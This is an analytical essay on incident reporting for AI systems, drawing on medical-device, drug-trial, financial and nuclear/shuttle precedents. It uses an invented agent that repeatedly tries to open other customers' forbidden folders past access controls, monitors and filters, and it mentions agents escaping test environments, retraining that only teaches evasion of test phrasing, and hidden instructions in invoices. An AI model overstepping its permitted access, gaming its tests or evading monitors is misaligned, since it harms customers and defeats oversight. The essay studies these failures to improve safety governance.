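An agent that opens forbidden folders of dummy files in a sealed test environment cannot hurt anyone, so the conditional probability of harm is practically zero. But if the developer sells the same model, a repeat among customers might be dangerous, so the FDA's test could give the opposite answer. To apply that test fairly, the developer should consider the barriers that customers actually have. Evaluators often remove a safeguard to see what a model will do, and a safeguard removed on purpose has not failed. But if the agent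 gets out of the test environment and reaches real systems, as happened in some of the agent incidents of 2026, the test environment was itself a barrier that failed.

A breach with no known victim is harder to classify. If the agent copies customers' records to a public server and there is no sign that anyone has opened them, this is a harm event only if the law treats exposure itself as harm. Otherwise, it is a near miss with no barriers left, and the customers are unharmed only if nobody has found the files.

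Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested criteria for passing AI incidents to authorities. In one case, a platform for AI agents had exposed a database. They rated the actual harm at 2 to 3 out of 5, but judged that it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the flaw. The case met their near-miss criterion, which covers closely averted incidents that reveal a failure mode affecting other systems.

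Sometimes a developer cannot find out whether harm occurred. It may be able to read a conversation in which its model gave a user real help with a biological weapon, but have no way to learn what the user did next. Calling this a near miss would assume that no harm followed. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers escalate a short list of events without waiting for proof of harm: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the files that make it work), and loss of the developer's control over a model. They argue that this is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is probable, and no single party can see both the cause and the result.

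The evidence comes from a desk exercise on ten incidents that the researchers selected, so it identifies gaps in reporting criteria but not how common they are. But the argument about visibility does not depend on the sample. If a developer cannot see the outcome of an event, it cannot treat the absence of known victims as evidence that a barrier held.

### Counting barriers without failure rates

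The obvious objection to using conditional probabilities for AI is that developers lack the data. The NRC has a risk model for each plant and decades of reports on how equipment fails. An AI developer may have changed its monitor last month, and attackers may have changed their methods since, so earlier data may no longer apply. Gomez and colleagues make the general point that nobody can apply a threshold that depends on data no one has.

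Aviation's Event Risk Classification uses the effectiveness of the barriers that remained instead of a conventional estimate of probability, according to ICAO. A reviewer needs to know which barriers failed, which one stopped the event and what was left. An AI developer could often get this information from its logs within days. It could record that one barrier remained without knowing whether that barrier fails 1 time in 20 or 1 in 200.

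Counting barriers still requires some estimates. According to ICAO training material, judging barriers is partly subjective, though a good understanding of typical scenarios helps. The European weights also depend on judgement, because someone had to decide that good design should count five times as much as a last-moment recovery. A simple count would treat a filter that misses 1 command in 20 the same as one that misses half.

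Independence is the more serious assumption. Suppose the agent's three barriers all consult the same list of which customer owns which folder, and the list is wrong in 0.9% of attempts. When it is wrong, every barrier treats the forbidden folder as permitted and lets the command through. When it is right, the barriers fail independently at the original rates. The probability that the filter fails, given that the other two have failed, is then

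(0.009 + 0.991 × 0.0005) ÷ (0.009 + 0.991 × 0.01) ≈ 0.5.

So an attempt that has passed two barriers does harm with probability 0.5, compared with 0.05 when the barriers are assumed to be independent. This is because the first two failures raise the chance that the list is wrong from 0.9% to about 48%. The probability of harm from any one attempt is also higher than it would be under independence, at about 0.0095 compared with 0.0005.

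Testing each barrier separately would hardly reveal the problem, because the access control and the monitor would each miss 10.8% of attempts instead of 10%, and the filter 5.9% instead of 5%. The developer would have to test them together or examine what they have in common. For example, a disguised instruction that gets past the agent might also get past a monitor built on the same model.

The European scheme adds up weights without correcting for shared causes, but it lets reviewers classify a barrier as "failed assumed" when they lack the information to be sure. When two barriers have failed and an AI developer does not yet know why, it could likewise assume the third has failed until it has ruled out a common cause. This would produce some reports about filters that turn out to be sound. In the example, though, ignoring the shared list would make the developer underestimate the danger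 tenfold when deciding whether to notify.

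## Signs that a known risk is no longer under control

A developer that accepts a known risk has some estimate of how often the failure occurs, how much damage it does and what usually stops it. Mitigation stops being adequate when the remaining risk, which engineers call the residual risk, rises above the level the developer accepted. It is also inadequate if the developer finds that its estimate had no sound basis, because then nobody knows how high the risk is.

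Take the invented agent with its original barriers, each of which misses 1 attempt in 100. Its residual risk is the product of four quantities:

tasks per week × attempts per task × share of attempts that pass every barrier × damage per escape.

The first three numbers give an expected 0.0002 escapes a week. Any of the four numbers can grow, and the developer can also learn that it had no good reason to believe one of them.

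| Sign | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|
| Events are more frequent than estimated | Reviewers find 7 forbidden attempts in a sample of 10,000 tasks, where the card predicts 2. |
| Events are more severe | The agent deletes a file. According to the card, at worst it reads one file and changes nothing. |
| A barrier has failed | A routine check shows that the access control has been off since the last update. |
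| The same failure has returned after a fix | In March the developer retrained the agent to stop looking for missing files in other customers' folders. In May it does so again. |
| Capability or exposure has grown | A new model looks for another route when the access control blocks it, or customers start running ten million tasks a week instead of one million. |
| An assumption behind the acceptance was false | Engineers discover that all three barriers consult the same list of folder owners. |

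A failed barrier, a rise in use or a false assumption can be discovered before the agent harms anyone. A rise in use is especially easy to overlook because ten times as many tasks produce ten times as many escapes, while every figure on the card remains correct. The US rule on trials of unapproved drugs (eCFR) already requires companies to report findings from animal or laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people, even if no patient has had a reaction. Under the rule, such a finding would ordinarily lead the company to change the trial's protocol, consent form or brochure. The discovery of the shared list would meet a similar test for AI, since the developer would have to rewrite the card's account of its barriers.

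A sign is a reason to recalculate the risk, which may still be acceptable. If forbidden attempts triple but the developer has also added a fourth barrier that misses 1 in 10, expected escapes fall by 70%, and the developer could fairly argue that the risk is under better control than before. This holds only if the new barrier shares no weakness with the other three.

None of the six signs depends on whether the risk is new. Gomez and colleagues considered making novelty a separate criterion for escalating AI incidents but decided against it. They reasoned that two other criteria, on earlier patterns and on near misses, already covered the parts of novelty that mattered, including whether controls were adequate.

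### Duties to report an increase

Article 88 of the EU Medical Devices Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), complements the exemption for expected side-effects. It requires manufacturers to report any "statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity" of these side-effects, or of incidents that are not serious. This applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and has led, or may lead, to risks that are unacceptable given the benefits. Manufacturers measure the increase against the frequency or severity that they gave as foreseeable in their technical documentation and product information.

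The European Commission's proposal of December 2025 would delete the condition about unacceptable risks. A manufacturer would then have to report an increase that could significantly affect the balance, without first concluding that its product had become unacceptably dangerous. This could well produce more reports, although the proposal as a whole is meant to reduce burdens. The proposal was still in the legislative procedure when Amand-Eeckhout described it in March 2026.

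Manufacturers of diagnostic tests must report any significant increase in expected erroneous results over the test's stated performance, whether or not they have found the risk unacceptable.

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025) is draft guidance on these duties. The consultancy Casus Consulting, which shares the draft, notes that the group has not formally published it. Under the draft, manufacturers set thresholds in advance and compare worldwide events against them. Its examples include an adhesive patch that causes more skin rashes than its documentation states, and an eye device whose side effects escalate from mild irritation to corneal abrasions. The draft also recommends counting events from similar older devices, because historical data makes trends easier to detect. An AI developer that restarted its count with every new model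 might never have enough data to see a trend.

MDCG's *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024), an earlier version, required quantitative data for the risk assessment, but the 2025 draft allows qualitative assessment where appropriate. A similar allowance would help with AI risks that nobody can yet quantify, though it would also give developers more room to argue that nothing had changed.

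The American rule for drug trials requires the company to report any "clinically important increase in the rate" of a serious suspected reaction over the rate listed in the protocol or brochure. Even an expected reaction is therefore reportable if it happens too often. The 15-day limit starts when the company determines that the information qualifies, so a slow analysis delays the deadline. The 7-day limit starts when the company first receives the information.

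A statistically significant increase can have little practical importance. The invented agent makes about 200 forbidden attempts a week. At that rate, a week with 240 or more would have less than a 1% probability, so the increase would be statistically significant, but a rise of one fifth hardly changes the danger. In a small sample, even a doubled rate can be impossible to distinguish from chance. The EU rule requires an increase to be both significant and important, while the American rule requires only importance and so allows a report before the numbers are conclusive.

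### A test for a rising rate

Suppose the developer's reviewers read the full logs of 10,000 randomly chosen tasks each month, because automatic counters miss some kinds of misbehaviour. The card predicts 2 forbidden attempts in a sample of that size. If attempts occur independently and at a constant average rate, the number in a sample follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* events when λ are expected is

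e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

With λ = 2, the probability of 7 or more events is about 0.0045, or 1 in 220, so the developer could reasonably take a count of 7 as a sign that the rate has risen.

A developer that checks 20 risk categories every month runs 240 tests a year. If 2 events are expected in every category each month and each test has a 0.0045 chance of a false alarm, the developer should expect about one false alarm a year (240 × 0.0045 ≈ 1.1) even if nothing has changed. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real increases.

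| Alarm threshold | Probability of a false alarm in one test | False alarms in 240 tests | Probability of noticing a doubled rate in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more events | 0.053 | 12.6 | 0.37 |
| 6 or more | 0.017 | 4.0 | 0.21 |
| 7 or more | 0.0045 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 8 or more | 0.0011 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

One false alarm a year is a tolerable burden for a developer and an authority. The last column is more worrying because it shows that an alarm at 7 would miss a doubled rate in about eight months out of nine. The developer can detect a doubling much more reliably by also checking the running total. It expects 24 events over a year, and a doubled rate would produce about 48. If the rate had not changed, a total that high would occur by chance only about once in 100,000 years of such monitoring.

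The calculation treats the baseline rate of 2 in 10,000 as exact. If that rate comes from 2 attempts in a single test of 10,000 tasks, the true rate could easily be higher. If two samples of equal size have the same underlying rate and 9 events between them, the probability that 7 or more fall in the later sample is 46/512, or about 0.09. The 7 events are therefore strong evidence of an increase only if the baseline is well measured.

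Events also tend to cluster. One customer with badly named folders might cause seven attempts in an afternoon, and the Poisson formula would then greatly understate the probability of a high count. Reviewers can reduce the problem by counting those attempts as one event in the test, as long as they still record all seven.

### What the rate test misses

The most serious gap concerns rare catastrophes. With the access control off, the developer should expect 0.02 escapes a week, so there is about a 60% chance that the first six months will pass without one, and nobody would want to wait for seven escapes. Counting attempts wouldn't reveal that the control is off either, because the number of attempts doesn't change.

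Counting the attempts that reach each barrier solves part of this problem. About 2 attempts a week reach the monitor while the access control works, and all 200 do when it is off. A developer that kept these counts would see the failure within a day, long before an escape. This method works for frequent attempts that several barriers can stop. It helps much less with a risk such as theft of the model's weights, where the first recorded attempt may succeed. For such risks, the developer has to test the barriers directly.

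The count can also change because detection has changed. Suppose a new monitor detects 90% of forbidden attempts where the old one detected 45%. Recorded attempts double although the agent is no worse, and a developer that had to report the increase might regret improving its monitor. It is more dangerous if attempts double while the share detected halves, because the recorded rate then stays at the figure given in the card.

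The developer can check for this by running both monitors on the same logs, or by planting known violations and measuring how many each monitor catches. Drug trials use a control group. Some medical events are common in patients whether or not they take the drug, so under the American rule a company reports these when an aggregate analysis shows that they are more frequent in the treated group. When both groups are in the trial at the same time, a change in how doctors look for the event affects both. An AI developer could leave its previous model running on a small share of tasks and compare the two models.

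A baseline that drifts upward can hide a large increase. If forbidden attempts grow by 10% a month and the developer compares each month with the one before, it never sees a jump. After a year the expected count has risen from 2 to 2 × 1.1¹² ≈ 6.3, more than three times the original rate. Comparing every month with the figure in the original card prevents this, but only if the developer can't quietly change the card. MDCG's 2025 draft shows how a baseline can legitimately change. Once a manufacturer has analysed a new type of event and judged the residual risk, the event counts as expected, and the manufacturer quantifies it and uses that figure to detect later trends. An AI developer could follow the same steps to make a higher rate the new normal. It should therefore have to justify any upward revision as a fresh decision to accept the risk, and keep the old figure on record. (The EU's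 code of practice also has conditions for revising a Model Report.)

### Failures that return after a fix

If a developer says it has eliminated a failure, one recurrence with the same cause disproves the claim. If the developer said only that it had made the failure rarer, the recurrence might be one of the few it still expected, and checking the claim requires counting recurrences over some period.

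A short period without failures is weak evidence that a fix has worked. If the fix did nothing and forbidden attempts continued at the old rate of 2 per monthly sample, about one sample in seven would still contain none (e⁻² ≈ 0.14). The probability of two clean samples in a row is about 0.02, and of three about 0.002. The developer in the example should therefore wait at least two months before calling the problem solved, and much longer if the original failure was rarer.

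In an example from MDCG's 2025 draft, a corrective action counts as effective when the number of events has fallen below the threshold and no further countries have recorded events. On the figures above, this would be a weak test, because with a threshold of 7 and a true rate twice the original, the count is below the threshold in 89% of months even without a fix. Developers should set a standard for ending an alarm that is separate from the one for raising it, and base it on the rate they originally accepted.

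A failure that returns also suggests that the developer may have misunderstood its cause. If an agent was retrained to stop searching other folders and resumed two months later, the training may have taught it only to avoid the phrasing used in the tests. That casts doubt on other fixes that used the same method, so the developer should check them even if the failures they addressed have not returned.

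### Adding small events together

Some events are too small to report individually but serious when taken together. Two EU rules cover such repeated events in very similar wording. One is the European Commission's *Recurring incidents* (2024), which is Article 4 of Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. That regulation supplements NIS2, a cybersecurity directive, for certain digital companies. The other is Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which supplements DORA, a regulation on the digital resilience of banks and other financial firms.

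| Condition | NIS2 implementing regulation | DORA delegated regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Number and period | At least twice within 6 months | At least twice within 6 months |
| Cause | The same apparent root cause | The same apparent root cause |
| Combined effect | Direct financial loss to the company above €500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower | The ordinary test for a major incident, which requires an effect on critical services and usually two or more thresholds, such as those for clients affected, reputation and downtime |

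The loss threshold comes from Article 3, reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive* (2024). If the NIS2 rule applied to the invented developer and its turnover last year was €40 million, the threshold would be €500,000, because that is lower than 5% of turnover (€2 million). Suppose an out-of-date list of folder owners lets the agent into the wrong folders three times, and the developer loses €150,000 in January, €200,000 in March and €180,000 in May. No single loss reaches the threshold, but the total is €530,000, so in May the three events become one significant incident. If turnover had been €6 million, the threshold would have been €300,000, and the total would have passed it in March.

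Whether the developer must report also depends on the cause. If the May loss came from a stolen password instead of the outdated list, the two remaining events with a common cause would total €350,000, and the developer would have nothing to report under this rule. A company therefore has an interest in describing causes narrowly, for example as a missing entry for one customer in January and for another in March. But the rule requires only an "apparent" common cause, so the company can't wait for final proof before adding the events together. Gomez and colleagues would group AI incidents by three kinds of root cause (technical, capability and contextual), with a different time window for each. Agreed categories would make narrow descriptions harder to defend, although a category such as "capability" could group failures that need different remedies.

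In the recitals to a delegated regulation under DORA, the European Commission explains that recurring incidents can indicate significant weaknesses in how a firm manages incidents and risks. DORA requires firms to check for recurring incidents every month, though microenterprises and some other smaller firms are exempt. Firms then send the information in aggregated form, under the Commission's *Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025).

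That reasoning would also apply to repeats that did no damage, but the DORA rule requires a combined effect, and three attempts that the last barrier stopped have none. The NIS2 threshold is broader because it includes losses that an incident "is capable of causing", so a series of near misses could apparently qualify if together they could have cost the company more than €500,000. A rule for AI could instead combine the probabilities of harm. If three independent attempts each have a 5% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 14%, and an authority may want to know about that even if all three failed.

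### Continuing harms and tolerances

Events can be added together only if they are separate. Gomez and colleagues describe "standing conditions", low-level harms that continue across a large population with no clear beginning or end. Their main example is OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If the presence of the harm triggers a notification, the developer must keep notifying indefinitely and the reports mean little, but if it doesn't, the authority may not learn about these users at all.

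Gomez and colleagues propose that developers report abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm. They borrow the idea from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Developers would first agree on categories of harm, since OpenAI's risk factors only partly overlap with the "disempowerment potential" that Anthropic measures in conversations with Claude. They would then monitor these categories continuously instead of publishing occasional snapshots. The next step would be to set the conditions for a report, which could be a sudden spike above the baseline, a sustained increase over a defined period, or a harm exceeding a fixed limit.

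A trigger that responds only to change from a baseline, the usual level, implies that the present level is acceptable, but 500,000 people at risk may already be too many. A tolerance avoids this problem by stating how much is acceptable. The Bank of England takes this approach by requiring financial firms to decide at what point a disruption becomes intolerable. For AI, a tolerance should cover the number of people affected as well as the rate. If the number of users doubled and the rate stayed at 0.07%, a million people would show the risk factors, but a test of the rate alone would detect no change.

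At this scale, statistical significance is almost useless as a filter. Chance variation in a count of 500,000 is only about 700, so a rise of 2,500, or half of one per cent, would be highly significant but could easily come from a small change in the software that classifies conversations. Someone therefore has to decide how large an increase matters. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that rarer harms have too few recorded AI incidents to establish reliable baselines without collecting data over time and probably pooling it across developers. They also say that no AI framework has yet adopted the principle, so its support comes from finance, where firms have had years to agree on what counts as a loss.

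### Who judges whether mitigation is adequate

The company makes the first judgement under each of these rules. The device manufacturer decides whether an increase is significant, the drug company whether it is clinically important, and the bank whether two failures had the same apparent cause. This is hard to avoid, because the company has the data and knows the product, but it also stands to lose from an unfavourable judgement. Gomez and colleagues point out that AI developers hold nearly all the early evidence of most kinds of incident and have the least institutional incentive to report it.

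Conditions declared in advance make it harder for a developer to explain an event away. Suppose the accepted rate is 2 forbidden attempts a month, and reviewers find 2 in April, 2 in May and 7 in June. At that rate, the probability of 7 or more in a month is 0.0045, which raises the alarm. The probability of 11 or more in a quarter is about 0.04, which would not raise an alarm set at the same level. Both periods are defensible, so a developer who chooses between them after seeing the figures can decide whether the alarm is raised. Article 88 addresses this by requiring the manufacturer to specify its statistical method and observation period beforehand, in its plan for monitoring the device on the market.

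The invented developer could publish similar conditions with its system card. It might commit to treating the risk as out of control if a monthly sample contains 7 forbidden attempts, if any attempt alters data, if a barrier is out of service for more than a day, or if use exceeds two million tasks a week. It would also have to list the assumptions behind its estimate, such as the independence of the barriers, so that others can check them.

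A developer that sets its own conditions in advance could choose thresholds so high that it would never cross them. Gomez and colleagues also warn that if every developer sets its own baseline, no one will examine the differences between them. Someone outside the team that wants to release the product should therefore review the conditions. The FDA makes recommendations on a safety assessment committee, comparisons of event rates between treatment groups, and thresholds for reporting in its draft guidance for drug companies running several trials. A similar committee at an AI developer would be more credible if its members did not answer to the executive responsible for the launch date.

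An authority can provide a stronger check if it has the information. Under Article 88, national authorities may assess a trend report themselves and require the manufacturer to act, but they can't assess a trend that the manufacturer never reported. If the developer periodically submitted its monthly counts, with the size of each sample and any change in detection, the authority could run the test itself with little extra work for the developer.

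No list made in advance will include every way in which control can be lost. The agent's developer might set thresholds for attempts, barriers and use, then learn that attackers can hide instructions in ordinary invoices, even though none of those thresholds has been crossed. To cover such cases, the developer could also treat a risk as no longer under control when new information would have changed the original decision to accept it. This takes more judgement than checking a numerical threshold, so the developer should record its answer and reasons at the time, before it knows whether anyone will be hurt.

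## Why a known hazard's recurrence may need to be reported

A developer that loses control of a known risk can repair the safeguard without telling anyone outside the company. The argument that it should also notify an authority has four premises:

1. The developer accepted the risk on the basis of an estimate, and a recurrence tests that estimate.
2. Organisations that live with a hazard come to treat it as normal, so they tend to misread such tests.
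3. People outside the organisation may need the information, or may have powers that the organisation lacks.
4. Telling them leads to action.

A better internal investigation might be enough if only two of the four claims, those about estimates and habit, were true. AI's record is too short to test any of the four, so most of the evidence comes from spaceflight, nuclear power, railways and aviation.

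### Testing the estimate

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in *Report Volume I* (2003), examined why NASA had kept flying with the hazard that destroyed the shuttle. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the heat protection on the left wing. The foam came from the left "bipod ramp", a wedge of foam shaped by hand over one of the fittings that join the tank to the Orbiter, the winged craft that carries the crew.

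The same ramp had lost a piece measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches in October 2002, two flights earlier. Before the next launch, NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99% probability that the area would not shed foam again, although nobody had corrected anything. The office had taken the rate of loss over 61 flights. This excluded three earlier losses that NASA knew about. It also counted the left and right ramps as equally likely to fail, though nobody had ever seen the right one lose foam, and it ignored the many flights without usable pictures. (One loss among 122 ramps gives 0.8%, which is presumably where the 99% came from.)

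The board counted seven foam losses, including the fatal one, in 72 flights with adequate pictures of the left ramp, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss over the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last, was 1 − 0.9² = 19%, compared with 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2% at a rate of 1% a flight.

NASA also needed an estimate of what the foam would do when it came off. Six earlier losses had ended in safe landings, but that record was compatible with a very dangerous hazard. If every loss had a 39% chance of destroying the Orbiter, six safe landings in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. NASA needed engineering analysis to rule out a hazard that dangerous. At the review before the next flight after the October loss, the presenter argued instead that foam had never caused damage that threatened a flight.

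Critics of accident statistics would object that small events often reveal little about disasters. The dispute goes back to H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer and claimed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many safety managers inferred that preventing small accidents would prevent deaths in proportion. Fred Manuele replied in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that serious injuries often have different causes from frequent minor ones. Preventing slips on a factory's wet floors, for example, would not make its boiler less likely to explode. Manuele added that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's files are lost.

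Near misses and accidents could have similar causes even if the ratio is wrong. In 2004, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared the causes of near misses, events with damage, and events with injuries or deaths on British railways. The proportions differed significantly for only 3 of 21 types of cause. This is decent evidence that the causes are similar, but it comes from one industry, and railway near misses may resemble accidents more closely than those in other industries do.

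The argument for reporting recurrences depends on the recurring event being an early stage of the harm the developer fears, not on Heinrich's ratio. Foam that leaves the ramp and misses the wing differs from the fatal strike mainly in where it went. Similarly, a forbidden command that passes two of the invented agent's three barriers has only one barrier left before it reaches a customer's folder. A developer would learn nothing about either harm from a hundred misnamed files. If a developer can't tell whether an event is on the causal path to the harm, it has a reason to investigate before filing the event away.

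### How a hazard comes to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had seen erosion of the joint's rubber seals, the O-rings, on earlier flights. Vaughan argued that they accepted more wear each time a flight returned safely with worn seals, until a departure from the design had become the standard. In her view, they had not knowingly broken the rules.

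Foam loss followed a similar course. The Shuttle's original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew or vehicle, so designers specified heat protection that only had to withstand tiny impacts, below 0.006 foot-pounds. On Columbia's first flight in 1981, debris damaged so many tiles that technicians replaced more than 300. Engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing the flight if they had known this would happen. Yet foam came off on at least 65 of the 79 flights for which pictures exist. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced how managers' descriptions of the foam loss changed.

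| Flight | What happened | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | The left bipod ramp lost a piece of 19 by 12 inches. | Managers closed the case after repairs to the Orbiter. The closing documents did not address why the foam had come off. |
| June 1992 | The ramp lost a piece of about 26 by 10 inches, and a tile suffered the largest area of damage in Shuttle history. | One office called this an "accepted flight risk". Another said that it was not a safety issue. |
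| April 1993 | Debris damaged a large area of tiles. | Managers called the damage "in-family". |
| November 1997 | Inspectors counted 308 hits on the Orbiter, 109 of them larger than an inch. | Managers called this "out-of-family" and tried fixes over nine flights. The fixes did not work, and managers eventually closed the case as an accepted risk. |
| October 2002 | The ramp lost the piece described above, which gouged the insulation on a booster. | Managers asked for an analysis, then let its deadline slip until after two more flights. |

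NASA defined an "in-family" problem as one it had experienced, analysed and understood before. In practice, it also used the term for problems it had experienced but did not yet understand, such as foam loss, whose cause engineers were still studying. The definition of "accepted risk" fit foam loss even less well, because it required the circumstances behind the threat to be unlikely to recur, and foam had come off on most flights. An AI developer could misuse a system card entry in the same way, by treating every later event of the same general type as already dealt with.

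The decision of October 2002 is the most relevant to reporting rules. NASA normally recorded a loss of foam from the ramp as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which obliged a named part of the organisation to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. A group of NASA's image analysts recommended the same classification for the October loss, but managers assigned an "action" instead, which did not hold up any launch. The programme's rules required discussion only of anomalies, so the papers for Columbia's last launch review left out the October loss. A duty to notify an outside authority of every anomaly would not have covered it either. A trigger that depends on the organisation's own judgement that something is abnormal is likely to fail once the organisation is used to the hazard. A trigger tied to an observable fact, such as foam missing from the ramp, would avoid this problem.

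NASA also had no process for updating a hazard analysis after an anomaly. Engineers revised the analysis when they changed the design or replaced a component, but not when the existing design behaved worse than expected. The board thought an update would have forced engineers to consider why the foam came off and what it could hit. In a later chapter of its report, *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the board added that safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support, even when they had the tools to assess them better.

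### Experiments on near misses

Experiments suggest that NASA's managers were not unusual. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to judge a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, in failure, or in a near miss that only luck had kept from failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the one who failed. That is a poor way to judge decisions, because the manager had no control over the luck.

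In another study, Dillon and Tinsley showed all participants the same failure data but gave only one group a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley attribute this choice to a lower feeling of risk, which they distinguish from the calculated risk.

When people have little other data, each safe flight should slightly reduce their estimate of the danger. Ordinary statistical reasoning could therefore explain why participants lowered their estimates after a harmless outcome, and Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation. It is less convincing when people already have a failure rate, because a few lucky escapes should then barely change it.

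Whether people become complacent also depends on how they interpret the event. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in a storm's path. People took more risk after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not happen, but more precautions after one they could recognise as a disaster that almost happened. A reporting form could therefore include a question about what would have happened if the last barrier had failed, or if the folder the agent deleted had contained files.

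Neither paper covers every kind of near miss in AI. Tinsley and colleagues limit the term to good outcomes that depended on chance, and exclude rescues by last-minute effort. Their results therefore apply directly to the empty folder, but less clearly to a forbidden command that a network filter stopped as designed. Experiments are also short, while an engineer may spend years on one hazard, under deadlines and with colleagues who disagree. These pressures could worsen complacency, or the engineer's greater knowledge could reduce it.

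The most serious objection to evidence such as the Columbia accident is hindsight. Investigators start from an accident and work back to the warnings. Other hazards recur for decades without killing anyone, and no investigation board publishes a history of those. Columbia therefore can't show how often a hazard that managers have come to accept will end in disaster, or that foam looked more alarming in 2002 than the Shuttle's other problems.

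The experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers decided who would hear about a near miss before anyone made a choice. Some of the Columbia evidence avoids it too. Image analysts asked for the October loss to be classed as an anomaly before anybody knew what would happen in January, and a reviewer could have found the faults in the 99% estimate without hindsight. The premise therefore seems sound as a claim about how people tend to judge repeated hazards, but it does not establish that most accepted hazards are more dangerous than their owners believe.

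Habit also affects how an organisation responds to a good warning. In December 1988, debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis and left 707 marks on it. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate over an antenna, and the commander later told the Columbia accident board that without the plate the heat might have burned through. During the flight, Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. Fourteen years later, when NASA discovered the foam strike on Columbia, managers did not ask the crew to inspect the Orbiter and declined to request pictures from orbit. The board saw this as a loss of institutional memory. An outside authority with a record of the 1988 damage might have remembered it, although it might not have checked its records.

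### Outsiders who needed to know

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the water supply to a steam generator. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve should then have closed, but it stayed open and cooling water kept escaping. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began almost exactly the same way eighteen months later.

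His crew was luckier. The plant was new and still working up to full power, as Devanney explains in *A Little Background*, so its core had less heat to remove. The operators also realised after about twenty minutes that the valve was open, and shut another valve behind it. At Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, the operators took more than two hours to realise that their valve was open. Because their instruments suggested that the system held too much water, they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, also attributes the accident to a stuck valve, and states that the operators' actions made the accident worse.

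Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors, which were nearly identical. Before the accident, relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with the company's reactors. The company had not told its other customers about these failures or stressed them in its training. Thirteen months before the accident, one of its senior engineers warned that operators needed more precise instructions, but the warning never reached the control rooms.

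Babcock & Wilcox already knew the valve could stick, but the hazard was practically new to the operators at Three Mile Island, who had to recognise it within minutes. A novelty test based on what the supplier knew would therefore have exempted the event from reporting when the supplier's customers most needed to hear of it. The situation is similar in AI whenever one company builds a model or a safeguard and others run it. If the invented developer bought its access control from a supplier, a software update that switches off the control may have done the same at every other customer of that supplier.

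The case gives less support to notifying an authority in particular. The supplier could have written directly to its customers, which would have been quicker. The American nuclear regulator did not yet have its accident precursor programme, and it had a communication problem much like the supplier's, so information it received did not reliably reach other plants either. If the regulator had received a tenth report of a stuck valve in 1978, somebody would still have had to notice what the ten had in common and send instructions to operators.

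There are nevertheless two reasons to include an authority. It has no sales to protect, whereas a supplier may hesitate to tell customers that its product fails because they could ask for a refund or sue. It may also be able to order a change, rather than only send a warning that customers can ignore.

Recipients often ignore warnings from elsewhere. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, people in other countries commonly respond to a nuclear accident by saying that they build or operate their reactors differently, or that they understand the underlying science. An AI developer can say the same about a competitor's model, and will sometimes be right, because two agents that behave similarly may have different safeguards. A report is more useful to others if it explains which barrier failed and how. Those details could also help an attacker until the weakness is repaired,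 which is a reason to tell an authority in confidence rather than publish the report immediately.

This premise is therefore true of only some recurrences. It is strongest when other organisations depend on the same component, when people at risk can protect themselves if they know, or when only an authority can require a remedy. Outsiders may have no action to take when the failure is in a tool that only its developer's staff use.

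### Reports that brought no remedy

On 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving London passed a red signal, SN109, and collided with an oncoming train at Ladbroke Grove. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 400, according to Turner (2024), writing for Britain's rail regulator. Railways call passing a red signal a "signal passed at danger". By the usual count, drivers had done this at SN109 eight times in the six years before the crash.

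Those events were on record, and Railtrack, which owned the track and signals, had held inquiries into earlier incidents in the area. The railway inspectorate also knew that signals there were causing trouble. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 2001, found that Railtrack had failed to act on recommendations from earlier investigations, one of which concerned SN109. He also criticised the inspectorate for not pressing the company harder. Drivers had difficulty seeing the signal, and fixing the problem required moving it, changing it, or installing equipment that would stop a train whose driver had missed it.

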